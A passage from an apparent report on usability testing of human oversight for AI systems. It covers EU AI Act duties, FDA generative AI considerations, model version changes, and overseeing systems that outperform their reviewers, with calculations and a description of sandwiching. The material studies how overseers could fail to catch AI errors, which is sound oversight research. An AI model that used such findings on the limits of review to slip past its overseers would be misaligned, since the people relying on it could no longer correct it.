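- intervene or stop the system.

The Act sets no test method, number of participants or pass mark for deciding whether a design has "enabled" overseers to interpret the output. A provider could argue that a good manual is enough, whether or not overseers then interpret the output correctly. That would be hard to maintain if 12 of 15 trained overseers took a missing flag as clearance. Article 9 does require testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, and a provider could choose to include the rate of correct readings among those metrics.

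Responsibility is also divided, because Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After an accident, the provider could therefore blame the hospital's training, while the hospital could blame the provider's screen. Evidence from interviews with representative users would help settle the dispute, which is a practical reason to collect it in advance.

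The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. In most cases, at least two people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, but this rule doesn't ensure that they understand the system's output.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards requested by the European Commission were delayed. These standards are to cover human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. There does not yet seem to be a recognised standard for Article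 14 with a method for testing whether overseers interpret outputs correctly. Until there is one, the procedure in IEC 62366-1 is usable, although it was written for medical devices.

### Device practice and AI practice compared

| | Device practice | AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | At least 15 from each distinct group, with realistic training | Often online participants or paid testers; professionals in small numbers |
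| Tasks | All critical tasks, in a realistic simulation | Benchmarks for the model; mostly short judgement tasks for people |
| Success criteria | Correct use in each hazardous scenario, defined beforehand | Accuracy and calibration of the model; average accuracy, agreement or trust among people |
| Errors | Observers record each one and trace its cause | Researchers usually count and average them |
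| Publication | Detailed results go to the regulator; the public may see one sentence | Model evaluations and academic experiments are public; developers publish few tests of users' understanding |
| Retesting | Depends on whether a change affects the interface or a critical task | Developers evaluate each new model; published repeats with users are rare |

AI practice is ahead of device practice in one row of the table, because anyone can read the academic experiments and criticise their statistics. A device manufacturer's best evidence about a misread display may stay in a regulator's files. AI developers who adopt the device method would do well to publish their results.

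### Products without a fixed use or user

A device manufacturer starts with an intended use and a description of the users. A general-purpose model has neither, since the same model may edit medication software in one office and draft a tenancy agreement in another. On this view, testers can't apply the device method to such a model because they can't list the tasks or recruit the right people.

Testers can evaluate an oversight role instead of a model. "A pharmacist who approves changes to medication-ordering software on this screen" specifies the user and task as clearly as "a nurse who programs this infusion pump". The company that builds the screen can write the risk analysis, even if the underlying model has other uses.

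Regulators are considering a similar division of labour. The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* in August 2026 to gather opinions, not as draft or final guidance. The paper discusses a master file on a foundation model, meaning a general model on which other companies build products. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any particular use, and the company behind each device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

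This works only where somebody is responsible for the role. A hospital that connects a general agent to its software has no manufacturer to do the testing, and a person who asks a chatbot about a rash is both the user and the overseer. Testing each role separately also requires many participants. For 20 roles, a diagnostic test with 15 people each needs 300 participants, and a measured study with 65 each needs 1,300. The model's developer could save some of this effort by testing what the roles have in common, such as whether people realise that a percentage refers to success, not safety. Each hospital would still have to test what its staff do with the figure, because that depends on the consequences of a mistake there.

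The FDA paper also considers borrowing from the way medicine evaluates doctors, whose licences are not limited to one task either. As Lenz (2026) describes it in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then undergo clinical confirmation, for instance through a trial on real patient data or a "shadow" deployment, which generally means that the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. This is a sensible way to examine a general system's competence, but a licensing examination doesn't test whether colleagues know what a doctor means by "probably". If nobody acts on the device's output during a shadow deployment, the deployment also gives no evidence about how people would have acted.

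Free text is also difficult to test because the summative test requires a finished interface, but a language model writes part of its interface anew each time, including the hedges. Suppose 5% of its wordings would mislead a typical reader. A test that used 20 wordings would have a 36% chance of including none of the misleading ones (0.95²⁰), and reducing that chance to 5% would take 59 wordings. Designers can avoid much of the problem by putting the confidence signal in a fixed field outside the model's prose, as the hospital's screen does, but the prose beside it can still sound more certain than the number.

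Varied output also makes it harder to define a passing result. Lenz points out that the FDA paper discusses performance standards but doesn't explain how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose outputs vary and may be continuously adjusted. There is little practical experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

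### Models that change before the test is over

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and 69 days later, on November 9, the company announced Fable 5.2. The hospital's measured study includes two reviews some weeks apart, so it could easily finish after the developer has replaced the version it tested.

Manufacturers can keep the old version in use until the new one is ready, and recalibrate the new one so that its figures keep their meaning. But recalibration corrects only the numbers. A new model may also describe its changes more fluently, report its progress differently or ask for approval at different moments, and any of these could change how people read the same percentage. The company that builds the interface may also have no control over when the model changes. IMDRF lists changes in third-party general-purpose models among the causes of declining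 device performance. Before signing a contract, a hospital should therefore ask its supplier how long it can keep using a tested version.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This may be the only workable arrangement for models that change quickly, and it would help detect misreadings that take months to develop. Some of the evidence would then come from real patients. Lenz notes that the agency suggested a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

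### Systems that know more than their overseers

The pharmacist knows more about drugs than the people who wrote the ordering software. An overseer of a future system may have no such advantage. Testing how well people review an output may seem pointless if they cannot judge whether it is right.

A person can read a signal correctly without being able to check what it describes. Manufacturers of glucose meters test whether people with diabetes understand the display, even though those users cannot verify the chemistry inside the meter. In the same way, a team can test whether an overseer knows what a percentage refers to, what a missing flag does not rule out, and when to ask for help.

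The harder problem is what a correct reading then requires. Take a yes-or-no question on which the AI is right with probability a and the overseer, judging independently, is right with probability r. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

P(AI wrong, given disagreement) = (1 − a)r ÷ ((1 − a)r + a(1 − r))

For an overseer who is right 80% of the time, this gives

| AI is right | AI is wrong when the two disagree |
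|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 4% |

If every wrong answer were harmful, an overseer following the hospital's 5% threshold would escalate a disagreement with the 90% system but accept the 99% system's answer, even when they believed it was wrong. With the 99% system, an overseer who understood the signal perfectly would pass the test but almost never intervene, so their review would add very little safety.

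This conclusion depends on two assumptions that are often false. The 99% may be an average that hides cases where the system does much worse, such as changes of unit. The overseer may also have information the system lacks, for instance that the ward has switched to a different pump. A useful test would include both kinds of cases and check whether people intervene in those cases and defer to the system in the rest.

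To write such a test, somebody has to know which outputs are wrong. AI safety researchers have proposed a method called sandwiching for tasks on which experts still outperform the AI. Non-experts oversee the system, and experts who took no part judge the results afterwards. In the hospital, ward clerks could review the agent's changes and pharmacists could mark the clerks' decisions. Where no expert is good enough, the team can plant errors or use questions whose answers became known later.

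A system more capable than its overseers may make mistakes that nobody would think to plant in a test, so catching planted errors is weak evidence that overseers would catch those mistakes. Without a reliable way to establish the right answers, developers also can't check the system's calibration, and testers can't determine how much overseers should trust its stated confidence.
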